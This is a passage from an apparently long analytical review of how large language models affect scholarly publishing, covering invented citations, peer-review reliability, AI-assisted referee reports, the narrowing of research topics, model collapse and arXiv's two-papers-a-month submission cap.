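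Editors also disagree about which papers deserve retraction. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, would retract any paper with an invented reference, because its authors took responsibility for the whole paper. Topaz and David Resnik, of the US National Institutes of Health, would retract only if the reference matters to the conclusions. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that an invented citation may count as misconduct if it serves as data, as it would in a review of earlier studies. A correction seems enough for one invented reference in an otherwise sound experiment, but it is a poor remedy in a literature review or a historical argument, where the sources are most of the evidence.

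Correcting a paper that cites a fabricated reference may not remove the reference from circulation. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that match no real publication and appear there only because other papers cite them. A careful student who looks up one of these works will find an entry for it.

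## Whether peer review can keep weak work out

Many of the papers with invented references or template findings had passed some form of peer review. Referees missed a lot even before LLMs existed, and they now have more manuscripts to read. Some also use LLMs to write their reports, but this may not make peer review worse, because in several tests the LLM reports were about as good as human ones.

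### How often referees agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. It measured agreement between referees partly by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two referees agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. The average kappa was 0.17. If each referee recommends half of all manuscripts, two referees would agree 50% of the time by chance and about 58% of the time with a kappa of 0.17.

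Disagreement between referees isn't always a fault. For example, an editor may pick a statistician and a specialist because they will notice different things. But whole committees also disagree often, though their verdicts ought to be steadier than one referee's. The organisers of NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by giving about 10% of submissions to two committees that worked separately. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that about half of the papers one committee accepted were rejected by the other (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021).

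The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so if the committees had chosen at random, each would have rejected about three quarters of the papers the other accepted. They agreed more often than that, but the fate of a borderline paper still depended largely on luck. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, later compared referees' scores with citations. The scores didn't predict citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. That is fairly encouraging for keeping weak work out, although citations are a rough measure of quality and a conference has less time than a journal to seek another opinion.

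### Planted papers and planted errors

Other tests used papers that should be rejected. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in *Social Text*, a cultural studies journal, that mixed real quotations from theorists with absurd claims about quantum gravity. He then revealed the hoax. *Social Text* did not use outside referees at the time, although people still cite the hoax as a failure of peer review. The editors asked for cuts, Sokal refused, and they printed the article anyway. The hoax suggests that editors may publish something they can't assess if they like its conclusion. It involved one article at one journal, so we can't infer from it what other humanities journals would have done.

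SCIgen, a program that three MIT students released in 2005, fills sentence templates with random computing jargon. A computer scientist who read a page of it would notice that it was nonsense. One conference accepted a SCIgen paper without review. Guillaume Cabanac and Cyril Labbé reported in 2021 that they had found 243 published papers with SCIgen text, and they estimated that computing had about 75 such papers per million. Presumably nobody had read these papers properly, so they are evidence about venues that skip review but little evidence of what a careful referee can detect. LLM text usually makes sense sentence by sentence, so a quick look no longer exposes it.

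The journalist John Bohannon ran a larger test for *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), sending versions of a fake paper to 304 open-access journals that charge authors a fee. The paper claimed that a chemical from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells more at higher doses, but its graph showed no such effect. Of the journals, 157 accepted it, 98 rejected it, and the rest had not decided or seemed to be defunct. Only 36 submissions drew comments on the scientific flaws, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

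Bohannon took many of the journals from a list of suspected predatory publishers, which collect fees and do little or no reviewing. Among publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on that list accepted the paper. More worryingly, 45% of those in a respected directory of open-access journals also accepted it. *PLOS ONE*, one of the best-known journals in the test, rejected it. Bohannon tested no subscription journals, so the results can't show that open-access journals are worse than subscription journals.

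A study at the *BMJ* is better evidence about serious journals. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent about 600 of the journal's referees papers with nine major errors added. The referees found fewer than three of the nine on average, and training them made little difference. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that, in an experiment at a machine learning conference, only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw.

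Several referees can find many more errors than one referee can. If each finds 29% of the errors and they search independently, two will find about 50% (1 − 0.71²) and three will find 64%. The true gain is smaller because referees tend to miss the same difficult errors. A second referee helps mainly by reading the paper differently from the first, and so may add less if both consult the same LLM.

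### Twice the submissions, the same referees

In 2026, editors are complaining mostly about the number of submissions. The Chronicle of Higher Education essay that reported submissions doubling or tripling also describes authors who finish a revise-and-resubmit in one evening. In a piece carried by Digital Humanities Now, the editor of *The Journal of Asian Studies* describes a massive increase in submissions and the work of sorting out AI-generated manuscripts. Belshaw (2026) reports in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles* that the editors of *Learning, Media and Technology* expect more than 2,000 submissions this year.

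Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles a sheen, "so they sound better, but the underlying argument isn't quite there". If Wexler is right, more weak papers now get past an editor's first look.

These reports come from editors who chose to speak up. Broader figures come from ScholarOne, a system through which many journals receive manuscripts. *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports that it handled 3.86 million submissions in 2025, and 33% more in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter a year earlier. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) reports that the increase was 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 manuscripts a quarter and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Part of this difference may be a statistical effect. A small journal that happened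 to have a quiet quarter in 2025 falls into the first group, and it will probably receive more manuscripts a year later even without an overall rise in submissions. This effect can't explain the 20% growth at the largest journals.

Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, also reports that editorial decisions rose by 43% between 2022 and 2025, while desk rejections rose by 72%. Journals desk-rejected 1.69 manuscripts for each one they accepted in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025, which implies that acceptances rose by only about 17% (1.72 × 1.69 / 2.49 ≈ 1.17). Journals have therefore turned away most of the extra manuscripts.

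Dahl treats desk rejections as a reasonable proxy for low quality, but editors will also desk-reject more papers when they run out of referees. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes this happening to a paper on bioinformatics software. The journal said that submissions had risen dramatically and that it lacked the capacity to consider the paper, a reason unrelated to the paper's merits.

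Referees have not taken on more work to match. ScholarOne has 54% more referees than in 2018, and invitations have more than doubled, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). But the share of invitations that referees accept has roughly halved, so they agree to about as many reviews in total as in 2018, or a third fewer per person. Editors need an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review, says Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne.

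Suppose a journal gets 1,000 manuscripts a year, desk-rejects half and sends the rest to two referees each. It needs 1,000 reviews, and at the current rate of 4.5 invitations per review, it must send 4,500 invitations to get them. The table shows what could happen if submissions double.

| Response | Manuscripts sent to referees | Referees per manuscript | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |
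| The journal changes nothing | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| It uses one referee per manuscript | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| It desk-rejects 75% of all manuscripts | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |
| It desk-rejects 70% of the extra manuscripts and half of the others | 800 | 2 | 1,600 |

With a fixed pool of referees, only the third and fourth rows are possible. Using one referee makes decisions less reliable. On another of Bornmann and colleagues' measures, a single referee's rating had an average reliability of 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. Averaging two such ratings raises the reliability to 2 × 0.34 / (1 + 0.34), or about 0.51, so a journal that drops the second referee reduces reliability by a third.

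Desk-rejecting 75% does no harm if the extra manuscripts are plainly bad. But at *Organization Science*, an expert editor screened each manuscript and the journal desk-rejected only about 70% of those with the highest AI scores. The last row applies that rate, and the journal still needs 60% more reviews. Editors have more to read in every case, and some deputy editors at *Organization Science* now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

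A journal can also recruit new referees, but they may be worse at reviewing. Neyazi reports complaints that most scholars learn to review without systematic training, and that this could matter more as editors look beyond the referees they know.

### Referee reports written with LLMs

According to Silverchair, 53% of referees say they use AI for some part of reviewing, and most of them have no guidance from the publisher. At *Organization Science*, Gartenberg and colleagues ran the AI detector Pangram on 10,389 reviews submitted since 2021 and found that more than 30% of recent ones showed some AI use.

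To see whether these reviews differ in content, they counted words associated with five topics, such as "mechanism" for theory and "sample" for data. They compared reviews of the same manuscript and allowed for each referee's usual habits. Going from no AI text to all AI text raised the emphasis on theory by 0.25 standard deviations and lowered the emphasis on data by 0.28. These shifts are modest, and the changes for the other three topics were too small to distinguish from chance. The reduced attention to data is still unfortunate, because a referee would find the problems with a formulaic health study in its data. The reviews also became much harder to read, by 2.4 standard deviations.

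AI-written reviews had no clear effect on whether editors rejected a paper. The estimated effect was an increase of about 5 percentage points in the rejection rate, with a margin of error of about 13, so a sizeable effect is possible. Gartenberg and colleagues suspect that editors ignore such reviews and rely on their own judgement or the other referees. If so, a paper with one human and one AI-written report has effectively had only one referee.

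Reviews at AI conferences show a similar change of emphasis. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, studied 188,198 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS and found that LLM-assisted reviews gave more space to summarising the paper and less to its originality. This would worry Metcalf, since a referee who never asks whether a paper is original will find little wrong with the fourth condition on a binding promise. But referees who used an LLM may have had less to say about originality anyway.

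*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) provides the best evidence that reviews are becoming more alike. Gusev had an LLM list the separate problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. For example, if one review raises eight problems, another raises six, and they share one, the overlap is 1/6, or 17%. At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference.

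Editors lose less than that near-doubling suggests. Three reviews of a paper raised 19.0 different problems on average, down from 19.9 a year earlier. The third review added 5.5 problems that were not in the first two, down from 6.1. Most criticisms still appear in only one review.

LLM use probably explains part of the rise. Two reviews that a detector flagged overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording might make criticisms easier to match, but when Gusev had an LLM rewrite old human reviews, the overlap rose by less than one point. Overlap also grew between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Those referees may have taken ideas from an LLM and written them up themselves, or something else may have changed. The detector also flags about 40% of human reviews that an LLM has only polished, so a flag doesn't show that the LLM supplied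 the criticism. (Gusev states that two LLMs wrote all of the study's text and code under human supervision.)

More overlap would also make referees agree more often, but a kappa above 0.17 would not necessarily mean better reviewing. If two referees repeat the same LLM's mistake, the editor learns nothing from the second. LLM reviewers also concentrate on particular parts of a paper. Gusev cites a study by Ghosh and colleagues in which LLM reviewers drew more than half of their criticisms from papers' appendices.

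A large experiment suggests that letting referees use LLMs makes little difference to which papers are accepted. ICML, a machine learning conference, received 24,661 submissions in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023. Some referees could use LLMs to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the work, while others could not use them at all. Kim, Deng and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted LLM use and randomly moved 10% of them to referees who could not use LLMs. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others. Reviews were about 7% longer where LLMs were allowed, and the senior referees overseeing the process rated them very slightly higher, perhaps partly because of their length.

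This experiment tested a ban on LLM use, and many referees broke the ban. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under it admitted using an LLM. In a sample of reviews, Pangram classed 59% as human-written for the papers moved to the ban and 37% for the other papers, so the ban changed only about 22% of reviews. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, and given the margin of error, permitting LLMs could have raised scores by up to about 0.05. If the ban affected scores only through those 22% of reviews, AI assistance could have raised a review's score by up to 0.05 / 0.22, or about a quarter of a point. That is small, but it is consistent with the earlier finding, which Wu and colleagues cite, that LLM-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 gave somewhat higher scores.

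### When AI makes reviews better

The bans are based on the assumption that an LLM's judgement is worse than a referee's, and for some kinds of criticism that is no longer clear. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the official referees and three AI reviewers. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it. On a score that combined all three judgements, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 60.0% and the best-rated human referee of each paper got 48.2%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were about issues that no human had raised.

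One of these papers presented a method for simulating molecules. An AI reviewer read the paper's code, reproduced its central calculation and found a kind of input that made the code crash. Few human referees would have spent the time to do this, and they could not have found this kind of weakness from the abstract or the authors' reputations.

The limit on criticisms favoured the AI reviewers. They could make at most five per paper, while the humans made nearly nine on average, and anyone's five best points will look better on average than their nine best. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, often because they didn't know the methods of a subfield or lost track of a long paper. All of the papers had eventually been published in good journals, so the study shows that AI can help to improve a decent paper, but not how well it would spot one that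 shouldn't be published. However, developers have released stronger models since.

The *BMJ*'s own comparison also favours LLM reviews, but it is tiny so far. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had one editor rate 25 LLM reviews and 10 human reviews, covering five submissions, on a five-point scale. The LLM reviews averaged 4.12 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, compared with 2.70 for the human ones, and 4.00 for constructiveness, compared with 3.00. The full study will cover 200 submissions.

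An LLM can also comment on a review and leave the verdict to the referee. In a randomised trial of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, summarised by Kim, Deng and colleagues, an LLM sent some referees suggestions, such as making a vague complaint more specific. Of the referees who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. The revised versions were about 80 words longer on average, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found them more informative. Referees who choose to revise are probably more conscientious than the rest, so the gain might be smaller if everyone had to revise, and a more specific complaint can still be mistaken.

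Each AI reviewer after the first would help much less. In the *Nature* study, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms and pairs of humans on only 3%. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* argues that if both referees see an AI assessment, they may investigate the same things and share the same blind spots, so an editor may learn more by giving it to only one of them. This only works if the other referee doesn't consult an LLM privately, which the ICML survey gives some reason to doubt. Authors can also mislead automated reviewers, so an editor shouldn't rely on automated review alone.

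Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial in philosophy or history. The *Nature* study's strongest example depended on code that anyone could run, but an AI reviewer has nothing similar to check in a paper based on letters that haven't been scanned.

### Where rejected papers go

A paper that one journal rejects can still enter the literature through another. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals rejected the great majority, but 808 of the 1,008 were eventually published. It is too early to know whether most of the AI-written manuscripts that *Organization Science* rejected will be published too.

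Repeated submission weakens peer review even when referees are fairly accurate. Suppose that half of all manuscripts are sound, and that referees accept 80% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones. Then 80% of the papers one journal publishes are sound. If authors resubmit rejected papers until they have tried five such journals, almost every sound paper is published, but so are 67% of the unsound ones (1 − 0.8⁵). Only 60% of all published papers are then sound, compared with 50% if every manuscript were published without review. LLMs also reduce the work needed for each resubmission.

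For a whole literature, then, peer review mostly sorts papers. Readers learn something about a paper from its acceptance by a careful journal. Siler and colleagues found that papers with lower referee scores later received fewer citations, so the sorting had some value. *Organization Science* still seems able to sort papers this way. Very few of its published papers have abstracts with much AI text, although many of those papers were submitted before heavy AI use became common.

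That journal could double its number of senior editors because people want to work for it. Dahl points out that the fastest-growing small journals often rely on part-time editors and volunteers. If these journals can no longer find referees, readers will learn very little from a paper's publication in them, while the top journals' approval will become more valuable. Someone who reads only the top journals may hardly notice, but a historian of a small region can't rely on them alone, because most of the relevant work appears in small journals.

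The top journals also make mistakes that others have to correct. The three leading journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers in Siler and colleagues' sample, 12 of them without review. Those papers reached readers because other journals published them and people still took those journals seriously.

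## Whether research is becoming more alike

Referees can remove errors from a literature without making it more varied. Research could become more alike in its wording, organisation, topics or citations, and any of these can change without the others. Authors who all use the word *underscore* may be studying different things, yet people often cite evidence about wording as if it showed that ideas were converging.

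The wording of papers has clearly changed since 2022. Their layout was already becoming more alike before then. The sources researchers cite seem, if anything, to be getting more varied. The evidence on whether research topics are becoming more alike is mixed, and very little of it concerns the humanities.

### Wording

Bekkerman and colleagues have the broadest data, from 2.5 million full papers in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences between 2015 and 2025. They found 796 words that surged after 2022 and 199 that declined, including plain ones such as *good*, *show* and *happen*. Between 2015 and 2025, twenty of the surging words together rose from 0.24% to 0.55% of all words in arXiv abstracts, and from 0.11% to 0.25% in the rest of the paper. Both shares more than doubled, but a 180-word abstract still contains only about one of these twenty words on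 average.

Individual papers haven't become more repetitive. Bekkerman and colleagues counted the different words in each stretch of 50 words, and found no significant change of trend after 2022 in any of the five disciplines. But they scored each paper separately. If every biologist used the same rich vocabulary, each paper would score well even though the literature as a whole was monotonous.

Comparing papers with one another gives a less reassuring result for biomedicine, where wording converged more than four times as fast after 2022 as before. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the licence notices, ethics statements and other standard passages that journals increasingly require. That is plausible, but they didn't remove those passages before comparing the papers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the convergence came from LLMs.

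### Layout

Computer science papers have become much more alike in structure. Among 437,980 papers, the share that follow a standard order of abstract, introduction, related work, conclusion and references rose from 25% in 2015 to 55% in 2025. The share that also have method and experiments sections in the standard places rose from 1% to 19%. Both trends began well before ChatGPT and didn't visibly change when it arrived.

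Some critics think that LLMs will strengthen such conventions. Kerimoğlu argues in *The Ghost of the Author* that standard formats make papers easy to count and compare, which rewards authors for following them, and that LLMs trained on these papers reproduce the format at scale. The argument is theoretical, without data, and mainly about the empirical sciences.

The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a similar argument about methods in *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*. Farrell's example is the survey experiment, in which researchers randomly vary the wording of a question and compare the answers. Survey experiments make it easy to tell a story about cause and effect, which political science journals like, so many scholars copy the method whether or not it teaches them much about politics. Farrell calls this turning research into a genre, and thinks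 LLMs will speed it up because they are very good at reproducing genres.

The figures on section headings are evidence only about layout, and a shared layout is mostly harmless because it helps readers find the methods section. A shared recipe for doing research is more worrying, since it can determine which questions people ask.

### How far apart two papers are

To compare topics, Bekkerman and colleagues reduced each paper to its scientific terms and how often it used each one. They measured the gap between two papers by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the papers use the same terms equally often and 1 if they have no terms in common. Suppose one paper uses *enzyme* and *protein* equally often, and another uses *protein* and *galaxy* equally often. They share half their terms. In simple cases like this, where *x* is the shared proportion,

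distance = √(1 − *x*),

so these two papers are √0.5, or about 0.71, apart. Real papers in the same discipline are typically about 0.98 apart, which in the simple case means that they share 4% of their terms.

For each discipline and year, the researchers averaged the distance over 100,000 random pairs of papers. The table shows how fast that average changed, in thousandths per year. A negative number means papers were becoming more alike.

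| Discipline | 2015–2022 | After 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 |

Mathematics and physics barely changed. Computer science converged throughout the decade, mainly because so many computer scientists now work on AI, though the convergence slowed after 2022. *Language model* was the 970th most common term in the field's papers in 2015 and the 28th in 2025. LLMs have therefore narrowed computer science by becoming a common research topic, whatever their effect as writing tools.

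Bekkerman and colleagues excluded 105 boilerplate terms, such as *creative commons*, *informed consent* and *conflict of interest*, from the biomedical figures. With these terms included, both biomedical disciplines seemed to converge much faster after 2022. Removing them eliminated most of that apparent convergence, and what remains is uncertain. In the health sciences, one of their tests favoured faster convergence by about seven to one, but this evidence disappeared when they left out 2025. The result for the life sciences was inconclusive. With only three years of data after 2022, they can't rule out that convergence has sped up.

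They call the remaining shifts imperceptible, since each is only about 0.06% of the distance. That makes the shifts sound smaller than they are, because nearly all pairs of papers are close to the maximum distance. In computer science, the distance fell by only 0.016 over the decade, but if it started at 0.98, the shared proportion of terms rose from about 4% to 7%. By the same conversion, the health sciences were at about 4.2% in 2025, which is still only a small change from the 4.0% that the earlier trend would have given.

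### What an average can miss

The average distance between random pairs of papers barely changes when papers on the same topic become more alike, because most pairs come from different topics, such as tooth decay and heart surgery in the health sciences. Suppose a discipline has 100 topics of equal size, so that only one random pair in 100 comes from the same topic. If papers on the same topic used to share 20% of their terms and now share 40%, the distance between them falls from 0.89 to 0.77, but the discipline's average falls by only 0.0012. The unexplained drop in the health sciences is close to this (0.0014), so it could reflect leftover boilerplate or a doubling of similarity within every topic, and we can't tell which from the average.

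Formulaic papers can also look diverse because their terms differ. A paper linking cadmium to depression may follow the same template as one linking vitamin D to kidney disease. Removing boilerplate may even hide this convergence, because the 105 terms removed include *datasets*, *publicly available* and *statistical analysis*, which we would expect to spread if more researchers were mining public datasets.

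The average also says little about rare work. If the most unusual 1% of papers disappeared, it would hardly move.

### AI tools and the range of science

Hao, Xu and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). They trained a language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI, and applied it to 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. It classified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI.

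Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Much of this gap probably reflects differences between the scientists who take up AI and those who don't. Among scientists with similar records up to the third year of their careers, those who adopted AI that year were ahead by only about 10% in papers and 24% in citations by year ten.

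Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics using a model that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. They drew 1,000 papers at random, found the centre of the points, and defined the "knowledge extent" as the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. For example, five papers at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 on a line have their centre at 4 and an extent of 6. If the last paper were at 5, the centre would be 3 and the extent 2. Unlike Bekkerman and colleagues' average, this measure depends heavily on the most unusual paper in each sample.

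Over many samples, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others, and smaller in all six disciplines. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws scientists towards problems with plenty of data, where they work in parallel without engaging much with each other. In support, they found more AI papers on topics where papers mention data more often.

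However, papers that use the same tools may look alike because of how they are selected and measured. The classifier picks out AI papers partly by terms such as *neural network*, and papers that share those terms will tend to be closer together in the 768-dimensional space. Hao and colleagues still found the gap when they compared topics with similar amounts of data, but this doesn't account for the shared vocabulary. A fairer test would compare AI papers with papers that share some other technique, such as magnetic resonance imaging. They also found some evidence against narrowing, since the papers that cite an AI paper cover 3.46% more ground than those that cite other papers. We would expect this if AI papers often supply tools that people use in many areas.

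The 4.63% figure is a difference between two groups of papers, not a measure of how much science has narrowed. Even if AI papers do cover less ground, they narrow the literature as a whole only if they displace other work.

The study also isn't mainly about LLMs. The AI methods it counts include principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old, and most of its data come from before 2023. A separate check on 4.8 million papers from the generative AI era gave similar but less certain results. An author who had ChatGPT draft a paper would count as using AI only if the title or abstract suggested it.

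### What LLMs suggest and what researchers publish

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested whether LLMs produce a narrow range of ideas. They had AI systems generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, with each idea starting from five related papers. The ideas were on average 7.5% closer together than human papers in the same area, although most of the prompts emphasized novelty. An idea that combines five papers will naturally land nearer the middle of its area than most of the papers do, which may explain part of the gap. Switching to a different LLM helped little. Referee reports written with LLMs also tend to raise the same points.

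In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 LLMs the puzzles behind recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. The hypotheses were similar to one another when they came from models that answer immediately, but as diverse as the human authors' when they came from models that reason before answering. The narrowness of LLM ideas may therefore be partly a feature of older or simpler models.

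Diverse suggestions don't guarantee diverse research, because people choose which ones to pursue. When Bao and colleagues had the preprints' authors rate the hypotheses, the researchers preferred ones that resembled their own work. How likely a hypothesis seemed to be true also affected their ratings more than twice as much as its novelty did. Funding may add to this caution. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026), a study of US federal grants, suggests that LLMs may so far have done more to align ideas with prevailing norms than to speed up research.

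Studies of what biomedical researchers publish have produced conflicting results. Bao and colleagues found that the average distance of medical papers from the centre of their field rose briefly after 2022 and then fell. They used only abstracts and describe this measure as coarse. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 mostly biomedical scientists and found the opposite pattern. The average scientist published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, about 16% more than expected from the earlier trend. The share who entered a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%.

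Zheng and colleagues also found that papers were spread more evenly across more than 3,000 topics after 2022, and that scientists who left their main field spread out more evenly across other fields. Scientists therefore don't seem to have all branched out into the same subjects, which could have narrowed the literature even as each scientist's work became broader. For example, if 100 specialists each wrote one paper on their own subject and one on the same fashionable subject, half of their papers would be on that one subject.

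Authors whose recent papers showed strong signs of AI writing already worked in more fields than other authors before 2023, and the gap widened afterwards. This is consistent with LLMs helping people enter unfamiliar fields, but adventurous people may simply have been quicker to try LLMs.

Both findings could be right, since papers might spread across more topics while those on each topic become more alike. Abstracts could also look more alike because LLMs polished them, even if the research hasn't changed. Biomedicine may be narrowing in some respects, but the evidence that it is narrowing overall is weak.

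### Cited sources

In their 2025 study of preprints, Kusumegi and colleagues found little sign that LLMs lead authors to cite the famous papers that appear most often in training data. After authors began to show signs of LLM use, they became about 12% more likely to cite books, relative to authors who didn't. The works they cited were also about four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations.

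Reading habits changed similarly. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books there 26% more often, compared with people who came through Google. They also opened newer and less-cited papers.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that LLMs lead researchers to a more diverse body of knowledge, but they measured the format, age and popularity of the cited sources, not their range of subjects. Newer papers have had less time to collect citations, so the results for age and popularity may partly reflect the same effect. If many authors cited the same few new papers, their reference lists would become more alike, even though each would look up to date.

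Zheng and colleagues come closer to measuring range. In their data, 37.4% of references in 2025 were to work outside the citing paper's own field, about 6% above the earlier trend. This figure covers all the scientists they followed, whether or not they used LLMs. Bekkerman and colleagues also found that reference lists in the health and life sciences grew about three times as fast after 2022 as before, and guess that researchers had begun using LLMs to find literature. Longer lists aren't necessarily more varied, and some may include papers that nobody read.

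### Models trained on machine-written papers

Developers train LLMs partly on published research, some of which LLMs now write. The worry is that each generation of models will learn from a slightly narrower literature and then narrow it further.

Rare ideas are the most easily lost. Suppose 1% of papers defend an unusual position and a model reproduces it at that same rate. If the model writes 100 papers, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them defends the position. A new model trained only on those 100 papers would then have no way to learn it.

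The standard reference on model collapse is "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data", a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, cited for example in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026). Shumailov's team trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second model on the first one's output, and repeated this several times. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly repetitive nonsense. The damage was much smaller when the team kept 10% of the original text in each round.

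Other work in 2024 suggested that the collapse came from throwing the human text away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the training data in each generation with adding the new text to everything that came before. Replacing it made models steadily worse, but adding to it did not. In a simple mathematical version, ten generations of replacement make the error ten times as large as in the first generation. If the data accumulate, the error grows by a factor of at most

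1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55,

and it never exceeds 1.65 times, however many generations follow.

New papers add to the scholarly literature rather than replacing old ones, so developers can go on training models on everything people wrote before 2022. Models have also improved greatly since 2024, even as the amount of machine-written text has grown. A collapse like the one in the first experiment therefore looks unlikely. But the mathematical result assumes that each generation adds the same amount of text, and it would be less reassuring if machine-written papers came to vastly outnumber human ones.

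A slower feedback loop could run through researchers who use LLMs. Bao and colleagues found that human authors predict that something will have no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and that every LLM they tested made such predictions much less often. In 91% of the cases where the human authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. Journals prefer positive results, so LLMs' training data contains few negative ones, and the models may learn to avoid them. Researchers who take ideas from LLMs would then test fewer predictions of no effect, leaving even fewer for the next models to learn from.

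The published record is consistent with this. In medicine and the social sciences, the share of abstracts that report at least one absence of an effect or difference had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT's release. Polishing alone probably didn't cause the fall, because these reports remained as common as before when an LLM polished 100,000 older arXiv abstracts. But another possible cause is that researchers moved towards large datasets, where even tiny effects are statistically significant.

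### The humanities

None of these studies measures philosophy, history or literature separately. Hao and colleagues deliberately left out history and philosophy. Kusumegi and colleagues pool some humanities papers with law and social science in their SSRN data, where the increase in citing books wasn't statistically significant. Metcalf's prediction about safe, technical and insular papers therefore remains untested.

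Insularity would be the easiest part to test. Researchers could check whether philosophy papers increasingly cite only other papers in the same debate, and whether the change is larger among authors who use LLMs. They would need to include books, which many citation databases cover poorly.

Safety would be much harder to measure, and comparing the terms papers use would probably not work. Anscombe's "Modern Moral Philosophy" attacked the concept of moral obligation using many of the same words as the philosophers who relied on that concept, so its vocabulary might make it look like just another paper on the subject.

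## What journals, repositories and universities have done about it

Journals, repositories and universities have tried limiting submissions, requiring authors to disclose AI use, and promising to keep people in charge of decisions. Most of these measures are too new to judge, and the early evidence on two of them is discouraging. arXiv received more papers in the month after it limited submissions than in the month before, and very few authors disclose that they used AI. Changing how universities hire and promote people might do more, but such changes are still mostly proposals.

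### Two papers a month

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has let each person submit at most two new papers per calendar month, with no more than three active at a time. The limit applies to the person who submits the paper, not to co-authors. A rejected paper counts toward the monthly limit, but one that the author withdraws before arXiv announces it does not.

Writing for arXiv, Boboris (2026) explains the reasoning in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Before AI, people could write papers only so fast, and volunteer moderators dealt individually with the few who far exceeded that pace. arXiv's September submissions grew by about 10% a year from 2016 (9,869) to 2024 (20,569), then by about 40% a year to 2026 (40,363). arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council,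 said that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

In October, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Growth of 40% a year is equivalent to nearly 3% a month. The author cap may have slowed growth a little, but one month is too short to tell, especially since many authors time their papers to conference deadlines.

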